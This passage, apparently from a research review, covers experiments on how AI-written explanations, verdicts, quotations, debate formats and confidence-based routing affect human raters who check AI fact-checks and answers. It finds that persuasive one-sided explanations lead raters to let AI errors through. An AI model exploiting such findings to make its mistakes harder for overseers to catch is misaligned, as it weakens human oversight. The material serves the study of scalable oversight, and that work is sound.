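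The formula also shows why a rise in average accuracy is poor evidence that raters are judging better. Suppose a layer makes raters agree with the AI 10 percentage points more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. In a true-or-false task, their accuracy rises 10 points on claims the AI gets right and falls 10 points on claims it gets wrong, so the break-even AI accuracy is 50%. If the AI is right more than half the time, raters' average accuracy rises even though they are no better at telling its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones.

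The figures of 58% and 70% are rough because each rater saw only four or five claims with a wrong explanation, and there were only 16 raters per group. The 8-point gain from adding the explanation to the passages was not significant (p = 0.07). For the 11-point loss, the spread of scores that Si and colleagues report implies a 95% range from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 26. If there was really no loss, adding the explanation would help with any AI, and if there was no gain, it would never help. The evidence for the 19-point loss from replacing the passages is stronger, since its range of about 2 to 36 points excludes zero.

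### Why a better AI does not settle the matter

Current models are right more often than GPT-3.5 was in 2023. An AI accuracy of p = 95% is far above both break-even points, so showing the explanation should raise raters' average accuracy. The table applies Si and colleagues' figures to 10,000 claims, of which the AI gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong.

| What raters see | Average accuracy | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 500) | Right verdicts rejected (of 9,500) |
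|---|---|---|---|
| Ten passages | 77.8% | 230 | 1,995 |
| Explanation | 84.4% | 325 | 1,235 |
| Passages and explanation | 84.8% | 285 | 1,235 |

Raters with an explanation score almost 7 points higher than raters with passages alone, but they also let through 95 more of the AI's mistakes. Their average is still higher because the AI is right on 9,500 of the claims, and raters score best on those by agreeing with it. Somebody who copied every verdict would score 95% and beat all three groups. If a developer employs people to find the AI's errors, the third column matters more than the second.

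One way to allow for this is to give a missed AI error k times the weight of a wrongly rejected verdict. The break-even accuracy for the AI then becomes k × loss / (gain + k × loss). With k = 10, replacing the passages with the explanation is worthwhile only if the AI is right more than 96% of the time, so it is no longer worthwhile at 95%. Adding the explanation to the passages is still worthwhile at 95%, because its break-even is 93%.

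Collecting several ratings per claim would not necessarily remove the missed errors. Suppose three raters judge each claim independently, and each has a 35% chance of being right when the explanation is wrong. Their majority vote will be right only 28% of the time. With passages alone, each rater would have a 54% chance of being right, and the majority would be right 56% of the time. Voting corrects mistakes that only a minority of raters make, but raters who have read the same persuasive explanation tend to make the same mistake.

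All of this assumes that raters would treat a 95% accurate AI as they did a 78% accurate one, and they probably wouldn't. People who learn that an assistant is nearly always right have good reason to check it less, and the few mistakes it still makes are likely to be harder to spot. Explanations from newer models may also persuade differently. Raters in the explanation group most often caught GPT-3.5's mistakes by noticing that it contradicted itself. A model that writes more coherent arguments for its wrong verdicts would remove that clue. But a better model may also write explanations that are easier to check.

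### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues tried the contrastive explanation as a remedy for overreliance. It shows no verdict, so raters have to decide for themselves which argument is better. Raters who saw it scored higher than raters who saw the one-sided explanation on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong (56% vs. 35%, p = 0.009), but lower on claims where it was right (73% vs. 87%, p = 0.008).

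Raters lost accuracy partly because ChatGPT argued well for false claims. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins, when he ranked fifth. Raters read one argument stating that he ranks third and another stating that he ranks fifth, and some believed the wrong one. In 41.8% of their comments, raters said they had judged by which side seemed stronger.

In another 26.9% of cases, the two arguments reached the same conclusion, and raters adopted it. For the false claim that only one original sled from *Citizen Kane* had been verified, for example, both arguments acknowledged more than one. Sometimes ChatGPT declined to argue the wrong side, which revealed the answer to raters. A model that followed the instruction more faithfully would not reveal the answer in these ways, so the contrastive format might work less well with a more capable model.

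The one-sided explanation did 14 points better than the contrastive one when the AI was right and 21 points worse when it was wrong, so by the break-even formula it is better on average if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. Passages did 6 points better than the contrastive explanation when the AI was right and a negligible 2 points worse when it was wrong, so they would be the better choice unless the AI were wrong most of the time.

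Later experiments with two-sided arguments found a similar pattern. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. Participants answered alone, then questioned an older OpenAI model that was known to get three of the four questions right, and answered again. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This group got 73% of its final answers right, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement.

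In an exploratory analysis, participants who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not on the questions the AI got wrong (p < 0.001). They also moved less towards the AI's answer in general. However, their probability estimates were further from the truth on average. Neither group exceeded the AI's 75% accuracy.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a two-sided format that keeps the AI's answer on the screen. The researchers recruited 25 high school graduates for each of five conditions, choosing people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person got eight problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and the researchers picked problems so that half of the answers were wrong. Participants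 earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. With reasons for and against the answer, up to 250 words each, they accepted more of the right answers (67.7%) and fewer of the wrong ones (46.9%). With a one-sided explanation of up to 250 words, they accepted 74.0% of the right answers and 58.0% of the wrong ones. Participants therefore rejected more wrong answers with the longer, two-sided text, which fits the view that the harm comes from what an explanation argues and not from its length.

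By these figures, raters would be more accurate with the one-sided explanation than with the two-sided one if the AI were right more than 64% of the time. That threshold is close to the 60% from Si and colleagues' data, though the match may be chance. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences smaller than about 13 points could easily be chance.

### What an explanation adds to a verdict

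Si and colleagues did not test the verdict separately from the argument for it. In the later experiments, every assisted rater saw the AI's answer, and only some also got an explanation. The answer alone had a large effect. In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 100 participants, people without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. The four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation, a heat map or a set of probabilities made no detectable difference.

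Persuasive writing added little harm in Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a given income. All saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction. Some also read an explanation, which the researchers had prompted the model to make neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The three kinds were similar in length. After each of the 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

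The researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Participants followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive explanation slowed them down and had less effect on agreement, perhaps because they found it overdone. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not improve accuracy.

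The experiment by Palod and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation and 41.9% with the model's full reasoning trace.

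More worryingly, participants judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. Participants rated the one-sided explanations as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written them afterwards to justify that answer.

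Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found that explanations slightly improved accuracy overall. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, using photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1 that was right on 75% of the listings. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.515). Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which matches these two differences weighted by how often the advice was right or wrong.

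Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding from this that explanations help people use good advice without doing harm, because the effect on agreement did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Each participant saw only four listings with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy on those listings. Overall accuracy also stayed below the 75% that participants would have scored by always following the AI.

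Another addition in the same experiment did make participants worse at rejecting wrong advice. Some participants saw two further AI assessments beside the overall advice, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. These raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040). The drop in overriding came from the listings where the two assessments agreed. Participants overrode wrong advice on those listings 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when they saw only the overall advice.

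The researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or not, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Both assessments also came from the same model, but participants seem to have treated them as independent sources. Showing the assessments had no effect when they disagreed.

The next table compares how these additions affect accuracy. The row for Palod and colleagues covers the one-sided explanation, and the last row comes from an experiment by Cohen and colleagues that used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

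| Layer and task | Change where the AI is right | Change where the AI is wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation added to passages, fact-checking | +8 | −11 | 58% |
| Explanation added to answer, exam problems | +13.6 | −3.8 | 22% |
| Explanation added to advice, car prices | +4.7 | −2.3 | 33% |
| Two further assessments added to advice, car prices | +4.9 | −6.1 | 55% |
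| Explanation added to answer, LSAT questions | +26.7 | +20.0 | None: gain on both |

The break-even is lower in the second and third rows partly because the starting figures in those experiments come from raters who had seen the AI's answer, so they already include any harm the answer did. Participants who saw only the answer or advice accepted more than half of the wrong ones, and neither experiment had an unaided group to compare them with. Jain and colleagues' comparison of assistants is better suited to separating the effect of the answer from the effect of what was added to it.

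The LSAT experiment is the clearest case of an explanation that helped people judge. Eighty students with technical backgrounds each answered ten logical reasoning questions and were shown ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. With the answer alone, they agreed with 62.5% of the right answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. Adding ChatGPT-5's explanation raised those figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. Explanations by human experts raised overall accuracy only to 55.5%.

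Cohen and colleagues changed the model, the task and the style of explanation between their experiments, so they cannot say which change made the difference. A reader can at least check an argument about logic from the text, and access to evidence may matter in a similar way. In the fact-checking experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also published as *Show me the evidence* (2026), the 208 participants could consult the evidence, and explanations did not increase overreliance. Even on the LSAT questions, participants with the best explanations left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

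## Ten versions of one AI assistant

To find out which layer of a fact-checking assistant's output misleads raters, Jain and colleagues showed nine groups of raters different parts of its work and gave a tenth group no help. The study grew out of a worry that an assistant can raise raters' average accuracy but still make them less accurate than they would be alone whenever it is wrong. Bridgers (2024) described this worry in the talk *Scalable Oversight*, before the team had results to report.

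### How the assistant checks a sentence

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, which the researchers trained on fact-checks that people had written. For each sentence, the assistant:

1. splits the sentence into separate claims, for example that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a large part of what a person needs each day
2. searches the web, getting about five short snippets per search, until it has enough to settle each claim
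3. picks out the most useful snippets as quotations, word for word
4. writes a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotations, and gives a verdict on the claim
5. gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which is "accurate" only if every claim is

The 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, when it was still called Bard. On average, about 33 of the assistant's 50 runs on each sentence passed the format check and counted towards its verdict and confidence score.

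Raters with help saw only one run. The researchers took the runs that had reached the most common verdict and chose the one scored highest by a reward model they had trained on people's preferences between fact-checks. So when that verdict was wrong, raters probably saw one of the more appealing arguments for it.

### Leaving the hard sentences to people

In the first experiment, 475 crowdworkers judged the sentences without the assistant, though they could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%). The AI alone was right more often than the majority vote, at 87.7%.

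But the AI was much less reliable on sentences where its own runs disagreed. This suggested confidence-based routing, which uses the AI's verdict when its confidence is high and people's ratings otherwise. With a confidence cut-off of 62%, the AI decided 1,638 sentences and people decided 280. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3% (p = 0.006). By calculation from the published figures, the AI was right on about 92% of the other 1,638 and the majority vote on about 82%. Routing raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012).

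The gain is small because the 280 sentences are only 15% of the set. People beat the AI by 11 points on them, which comes to 1.6 points overall, or about 30 sentences. The AI made roughly 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. People never see those sentences, so routing can correct fewer than half of the AI's errors, however good the raters are.

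The researchers picked 62% because it was among the cut-offs that worked best on these same sentences, and they had no second set to test it on. The 89.3% figure is therefore probably slightly higher than it would be on new sentences. Other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact choice.

### Quotations with and without a verdict

The ten groups then judged sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or less, and each person took part in only one group. The researchers analysed the 280 sentences that routing would send to people. The assistant was right less often on these sentences than unaided raters were.

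One group saw only the search results, and another also saw the selected quotations. Six more groups saw different combinations of the explanation, the verdicts and the confidence score. The ninth version, which the researchers called debate, showed two complete fact-checks side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The assistant's output included warnings that it could be misleading.

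Only the version that showed search results and quotations did significantly better than no help. Its raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters (p = 0.023). A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the unaided group, but the statistical results and the table below use 67.3%. Raters who saw only search results scored 68.7%. The six versions with explanations, verdicts or scores all did slightly better than no help, but not significantly. Debate came last at 64.9%, which was not significantly worse than no help.

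Average accuracy doesn't show most of what happened, so the table splits the 280 sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, including for the groups that never saw the verdict. The two approximate figures are estimates from the regression results Jain and colleagues report.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
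| The same, with explanation and verdicts | 69.8% | about 88% | about 43% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, raters with quotations did slightly better than unaided raters, so there was no sign of harm, though the difference could easily be chance. The explanation and verdicts raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong, as Si and colleagues had found with ChatGPT. The loss on the AI's wrong verdicts was statistically significant whether or not raters saw a confidence score (p < 0.001).

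Some groups saw a verdict without an explanation and others saw an explanation without a verdict, so the study can also separate the two. On the sentences the AI got wrong, both kinds of group did a little worse than unaided raters, but neither difference was significant. Raters who saw a verdict with an explanation or a confidence score did significantly worse. It may take both a verdict and an explanation to change people's minds, because a verdict alone gives raters no reason to abandon their own view, and an explanation alone leaves them to draw their own conclusion. The evidence for this is not strong, since one of the nonsignificant differences came close to significance (p = 0.054).

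Adding the explanation and verdicts to the quotations raised raters' accuracy by about 9 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 where the AI was wrong. By the break-even formula, the additions help only if the AI is right more than roughly 70% of the time. On these 280 sentences it was right 60.5% of the time, so raters were less accurate with the fuller version than with the shorter one.

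On sentences where the AI was more confident, its accuracy was well above 70%, and the researchers found that some fuller versions of the assistant beat quotations. This made no practical difference, because the AI working alone did even better on those sentences. Routing removes them and leaves raters with the sentences on which the AI's verdict is least worth following.

### Amount or kind

The versions differed in length as well as content, so evidence overload could in principle explain the losses. For the explanation and verdicts, this is unlikely, and raters were instead overrelying on the AI. They had the same amount to read whether the AI was right or wrong, but their accuracy rose when it was right and fell when it was wrong. Length alone should have lowered their accuracy in both cases.

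The two versions without any AI-written text are also evidence against a simple rule that less is better. Raters who saw only the search results took longer per sentence than any other group, perhaps because there was so much to read, and gained almost nothing from it. Raters who also saw quotations had more to read, yet took less time and scored higher. The quotations probably helped raters see which lines to read first. The difference between these two groups was not significant, though (p > 0.11).

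Unaided raters could already use a search engine, which may also matter. They could have found a list of search results themselves in a few seconds, but showing them only the two or three relevant lines saves them work.

The debate version looks most like a case of information overload. Raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version, and they were right 8 percentage points less often than raters who saw only search results and quotations (p = 0.003). The debate's two complete fact-checks also contain search results and quotations, so these raters would apparently have done better with only part of the material.

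The researchers suspect that many raters disengaged and ignored the assistant. That would explain why debate raters scored close to unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. They avoided overreliance, but they also benefited less from the assistant when it was right.

The content of the debate could equally be the cause, because two persuasive arguments for opposite conclusions can be confusing at any length. The researchers took the assistant's 50 runs on a sentence and picked the best-scoring run for each verdict, without having trained it to argue both sides. Neither argument therefore included a reply to the other, and the rater had to settle the conflict alone.

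Replacing one of the two fact-checks with neutral text of the same length would show which explanation is right, but none of the ten versions included such text.

### How far to trust the winning version

If none of the nine versions truly differed from the single baseline, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still reach p = 0.023 about 19% of the time. The usual correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.21, far from significant. The 95% range for the benefit of quotations is also wide, from about 1 point to about 11.

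The researchers retested three of the versions with new raters and a cash bonus. Raters who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right received a bonus equal to the hourly rate. Raters with quotations scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%. The difference was in the same direction as in the first test but about half the size, and it was not significant (p = 0.35).

By contrast, the harm from explanations and verdicts remained significant after correction for nine tests, and it appeared again with the bonus. The bonus did seem to make unaided raters more careful, since their accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = 0.049). Raters who saw the explanation and verdicts were offered the same bonus and still did far worse, so laziness doesn't fully explain the overreliance in this study.

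The raters were crowdworkers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. Professional fact-checkers might need the quotations less, or use them better.

There is a further problem with the finding that quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong. The researchers sorted the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was wrong, but a wrong verdict can rest on good quotations. The assistant might quote the right paragraph accurately and then misread it. A rater who saw only the quotation would have the evidence needed to answer correctly.

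The 280 sentences make this more likely. On each of them, at least 38% of the assistant's valid runs had reached the opposite verdict, so the evidence it found probably did not strongly support the wrong verdict. The result is therefore weak evidence about quotations that do, such as an advertising slogan that supports a false claim or a striking study that nobody could replicate. The experiment does not show that quotations are safe just because they are real.

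### The benefit disappears

A follow-up experiment produced the study's best result. The researchers gave raters search results and quotations on the low-confidence sentences, and this time collected more than six ratings for each one. On the 280 hard sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 84.5%. When this vote replaced the unaided raters' vote from the first experiment in the routing scheme, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%, a significant difference (p = 0.001).

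This comparison may reflect the effect of practice as well as that of the quotations. The follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters may have had practice, whereas the first experiment's raters had neither practice nor the quotations.

In a last round, the researchers ran unaided and assisted groups at the same time, again drawing on the whole pool. Unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first experiment, and 74.1% of the time on the 280 hard sentences, up from 67.3% among the ten groups. Routing with the majority vote of unaided raters gave 90.3%, and routing with the majority vote of raters who saw quotations gave 90.5%, a difference of about four sentences. Most of the two-point gain from 89.3% to 91.3% therefore probably came from better raters rather than the quotations.

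The fullest version of the assistant, with explanation, verdicts and confidence score, now made raters less accurate. They scored 70.0% on the hard sentences, while unaided raters scored 74.1% (p = 0.004). Among the ten groups, raters with this version had scored slightly higher than raters with no help.

| Round | Unaided | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate groups | 67.3% | 73.3% |
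| Ten separate groups, with a bonus | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Follow-up open to earlier raters | no group | 75.1% |
| Last round, open to the whole pool | 74.1% | no significant difference |

*Individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences.*

Jain and colleagues attribute the change to the raters' practice, both on the study's task and on similar tasks for other Google teams, and they call the combination of people and AI "a moving target". Practice would account for the pattern, because a rater who has become good at judging the sentences the AI gets wrong would lose more accuracy by deferring to it on those sentences and gain less by deferring on the rest.

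The people who came back for later rounds may also have been better raters from the start. The published comparisons can't rule this out, because they compare groups rather than the same people's earlier and later work. Some of the unaided raters in the last round may also have used the assistant before and learned from it. Under any of these explanations, a developer who employs a steady pool of raters needs to retest an assistant a few months after it passes its test on newcomers.

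### The same approach on other tasks

A preregistered experiment by an independent team supports the routing half of the study. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people from an online panel judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, with no explanation, and could search Google.

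The economists measured how accurate people were at each level of the AI's probability. They used this to predict how well five ways of dividing the work between people and the AI would do, then tested all five on new participants. All the predictions came within 1.6 points of the results. The best approach let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to people along with the AI's probability. Withholding the probability from those people made no detectable difference.

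Agarwal and colleagues also found the opposite error to overreliance. A person who weighs an AI's probability correctly can never do worse than the AI on average, because they can always copy its verdict. Yet when the AI was confident, participants did worse than it did. The economists attribute this to participants trusting their own findings too much, rather than to distrust of the AI. A bare probability seems easy to overrule, whereas Jain and colleagues' raters, who also saw the argument for the verdict, found the verdict hard to overrule even when it was wrong.

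Rishub Jain led two further studies to test whether the method works beyond fact-checking, and so far it mostly hasn't worked. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Routing questions between people and GPT-5-mini raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The AI's confidence did little to identify those questions, and it didn't help at all on the ones about deception.

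Xu and colleagues also showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the AI was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's answer was right (p = 0.006) and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) suggests that there is more to gain from combining people and AI, but that the gain is just as hard to achieve. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items from tasks on which both people and AI often fail. On 12.7% of the items, the majority vote of three unaided raters was right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The routing schemes that the researchers tried did slightly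 worse on average than using the better of the two sources.

Shi and colleagues found that two kinds of assistance made raters less useful as a check on the AI. One listed three candidate answers in random order, with a reason for each. The other broke the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers. On the items the AI got wrong, the raters' majority vote was right 36.7% of the time without assistance and 20.6% of the time with the candidate answers. With the smaller questions, and a different AI for comparison, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the items the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7 points with the candidate answers and 12 points with the smaller questions.

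Routing makes such a trade worse. A routing scheme uses the AI's answer on most items, 60% to 70% of them in Shi and colleagues' data, so raters who have learned to agree with the AI add little where it is right, and they still miss corrections they would otherwise have made where it is wrong. After routing, the gains from assistance on the items the AI got right mostly disappeared. When raters saw candidate answers, the combined system still lost 7.2 points on the items the AI got wrong. With the smaller questions, the loss was 1.7 points and could have been chance.

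Neither follow-up tested search results and quotations without the AI's answer, and neither assistant in the later study could search the web. Shi and colleagues still call this kind of help a promising place to start, based on the original experiment. They want researchers to try it on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, which a routing scheme does not send to people.

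## Reading effort and fatigue

Raters decide how much of the evidence to read, and whatever they skip can neither mislead them nor correct their mistakes. Si and colleagues' interface kept nine of the ten passages closed until a rater clicked on them, and Jain and colleagues suspected that many raters ignored the debate version altogether.

Raters who don't read everything may skip material, leaving it closed or barely glancing at it. They may stop reading once they find a reason that seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. Or they may read carefully at the start of a session and less carefully, or less well, as it goes on. All three produce quick judgments, but an experimenter can tell them apart by looking for different patterns.

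| Behaviour | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Skipping | Material stays closed, or open too briefly to read, even on early items |
| Stopping at the first adequate reason | Raters open some of the material and leave the rest, and changing its order changes their verdicts |
| Decline over a session | Accuracy falls from early items to late ones, although the items come in random order |

### An article, three paragraphs or an explanation

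Irons and colleagues also measured how much time and effort participants spent using each of three kinds of material. The 162 participants, all in the United States, checked five answers about each of three articles on threatened animals, such as where the study took place and what it found. One group of 54 could scroll through and search the whole article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

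| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (0 to 20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last row is calculated from the two above it. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers a group accepted is (acceptance − accuracy + 30) ÷ 60, with both figures in percent. For the explanation group that is (86.5 − 80.8 + 30) ÷ 60, or about 60%, so these participants caught only about 40% of the errors.

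Participants were no less accurate with the full article than with the other two kinds of material, even though it contained far more text, so there is no sign of evidence overload. But those who used the article spent 20 seconds longer on each answer than those with an explanation, and they rated the work as more demanding by about two points out of 20. Both differences were significant.

Participants who saw explanations had some reason to rely on them, because the researchers told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The researchers had actually asked the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. Participants trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their articles or paragraphs, but they gave the AI that had produced the answers a trust score of 5.4 out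 of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

How much a rater needs to read also depends on the answer. In an exploratory analysis, the three groups were about equally accurate on simple answers, such as the location of the study. On answers that drew on several parts of the article, such as a list of threats to the animal or a summary of recommended actions, participants with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation (p = 0.02). They were also more accurate than those with three paragraphs, but not significantly (p = 0.08).

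Participants given three paragraphs accepted fewer of these composite answers than participants given the article. The researchers speculate that people rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. That seems plausible, since three paragraphs could easily confirm two threats on a list and leave out the third.

It is unclear from the experiment how often people skip the material, because the researchers excluded most of the cases where they did. They discarded a participant's answers on an article if the person never opened it, or opened the paragraphs or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They replaced anyone who lost two or more articles this way. The results therefore describe raters who at least open what they are given, and a developer's own raters may open less.

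### Twenty news stories in full

In June 2020, Italian-speaking volunteers took an online test in which they marked 20 news stories, half of them true, as true or false. The website randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five versions of the test. In *FakeNewsLab*, Ruffo and Semeraro (2022) analysed the results of the 7,298 people who finished it.

| What participants saw | Average score out of 20 | Share who finished |
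|---|---|---|
| Headline and short excerpt | 14.79 | 82% |
| The same, with the full article | 14.51 | 70% |
| Headline and excerpt, with the source | Not significantly different from headline | 79% |
| Headline and excerpt, with other participants' votes | 15.31 | 80% |
| Headline and excerpt, with random numbers presented as votes | 14.43 | 79% |

People who could read the full article scored slightly lower than people who saw only the headline and excerpt. The difference was about a quarter of a question out of 20, but with more than a thousand people in each group, it was statistically significant.

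Participants given full articles seem to have stopped reading them early in the test. The articles ranged from a few hundred characters to more than 8,000, and the longest would take most adults about five minutes to read. These participants took longer to answer than the other groups on the first few stories, but answered faster from the seventh story on. Their median response time over the whole test was about a second below the overall median, and their response times had little to do with article length. They were faster than the other groups on five of the seven longest stories. Ruffo and Semeraro suggest that people had made up their minds from the headline, or that the article's style confirmed a first guess.

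The scores are hard to interpret because almost a third of the people who got full articles gave up, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who got headlines, and the analysis covers only those who finished. If the people who quit were less able or less interested than the rest, the full articles did more harm than the scores reflect, but the articles may have done no harm if the quitters were careful readers who found 20 articles too much.

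By a rough calculation, this second pattern would have to be strong to explain the whole difference in scores. If full articles changed nobody's score, and everyone who finished with full articles would also have finished with headlines, the difference would come entirely from the extra 12 people in every 100 who quit because of the longer texts. Those people would have needed to average about 16.5 out of 20, two points above those who stayed, which is a large gap when scores typically varied by about 2.2 points from person to person. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the articles gave people no benefit.

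Naming the source made little difference on average because it helped on some stories and hurt on others. Several of the true stories came from blogs and pseudo-newspapers and looked like clickbait, and participants who saw the sources were more likely to call them false. Another true story, about an attack on police officers in a Roma camp, resembled those that racist websites often publish. Participants believed it much more often when they saw that it came from *Il Messaggero*, a large national newspaper. Whether a source label helps therefore depends on whether the outlet's reputation matches the truth of the story, and in this set it often didn't.

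*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite for full articles. Each day, the researchers took popular stories from the previous 24 hours, from both mainstream and unreliable sites. Six professional fact-checkers judged the stories, and their most common verdict became the correct answer. Members of the public each judged three stories. Reading the whole article instead of only the headline and opening raised the share of correct judgments by 8.9 percentage points when the source was hidden and by 5.9 points when it was visible.

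Ruffo and Semeraro report that people with full articles were less accurate throughout the test, including on the first few stories, when they still seemed to be reading. This counts against the obvious explanation that three articles are easier to get through than 20. The choice of stories may matter more. Ruffo and Semeraro deliberately picked obscure true stories, some of them badly written, and participants marked 60% of all stories false when only half were. A suspicious reader would see more of the bad writing in a full article. Aslett and colleagues instead used the most popular stories of the day.

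Extra effort did not reliably help in Aslett and colleagues' other experiment. Encouraging people to search online for evidence about an article before judging it raised the share of true articles they rated true by 7.1 points, but it also raised the share of false or misleading articles they rated true by 5.9 points. One possible reason is that a search for a new false story mostly turns up other unreliable sites that repeat it. More effort may therefore not help raters if the extra material is poor.

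### Skipping an explanation that agrees

The clearest sign that people leave explanations unread came from an attention test in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). Online participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they saw a table of facts and made a first choice. They then saw the AI's suggestion, along with an explanation in most groups, and made a final choice. The AI was right about 73% of the time.

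In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to pick the option that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test in the questionnaire, 87% missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output in 44.8% of cases.

The rest of the data didn't support the researchers' initial conclusion that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. Participants were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's output. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds.

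These figures suggest that raters may skip what they don't need. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where every participant had already made the right choice and the AI agreed with them. The explanation only described which facts in the table had counted most. Participants spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed, so they seem to have saved their attention for cases where it could affect their decision.

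The lower accuracy of slow choices doesn't show that reading is pointless, because people spend longer on hard cases and get more of them wrong. An experimenter would have to compare the same cases with more and less reading time to measure what an explanation contributes.

Raters who skip an explanation because the AI agrees with them can miss a mistake that they and the AI share. The rates that Spillner and colleagues report imply that participants and the AI made the same mistake in roughly one case in ten. When the AI agreed with them, participants changed their choice less than 1% of the time. An explanation that revealed a flaw in the AI's reasoning would have been useful when both were wrong, but participants had the least reason to read it because the AI agreed with them.

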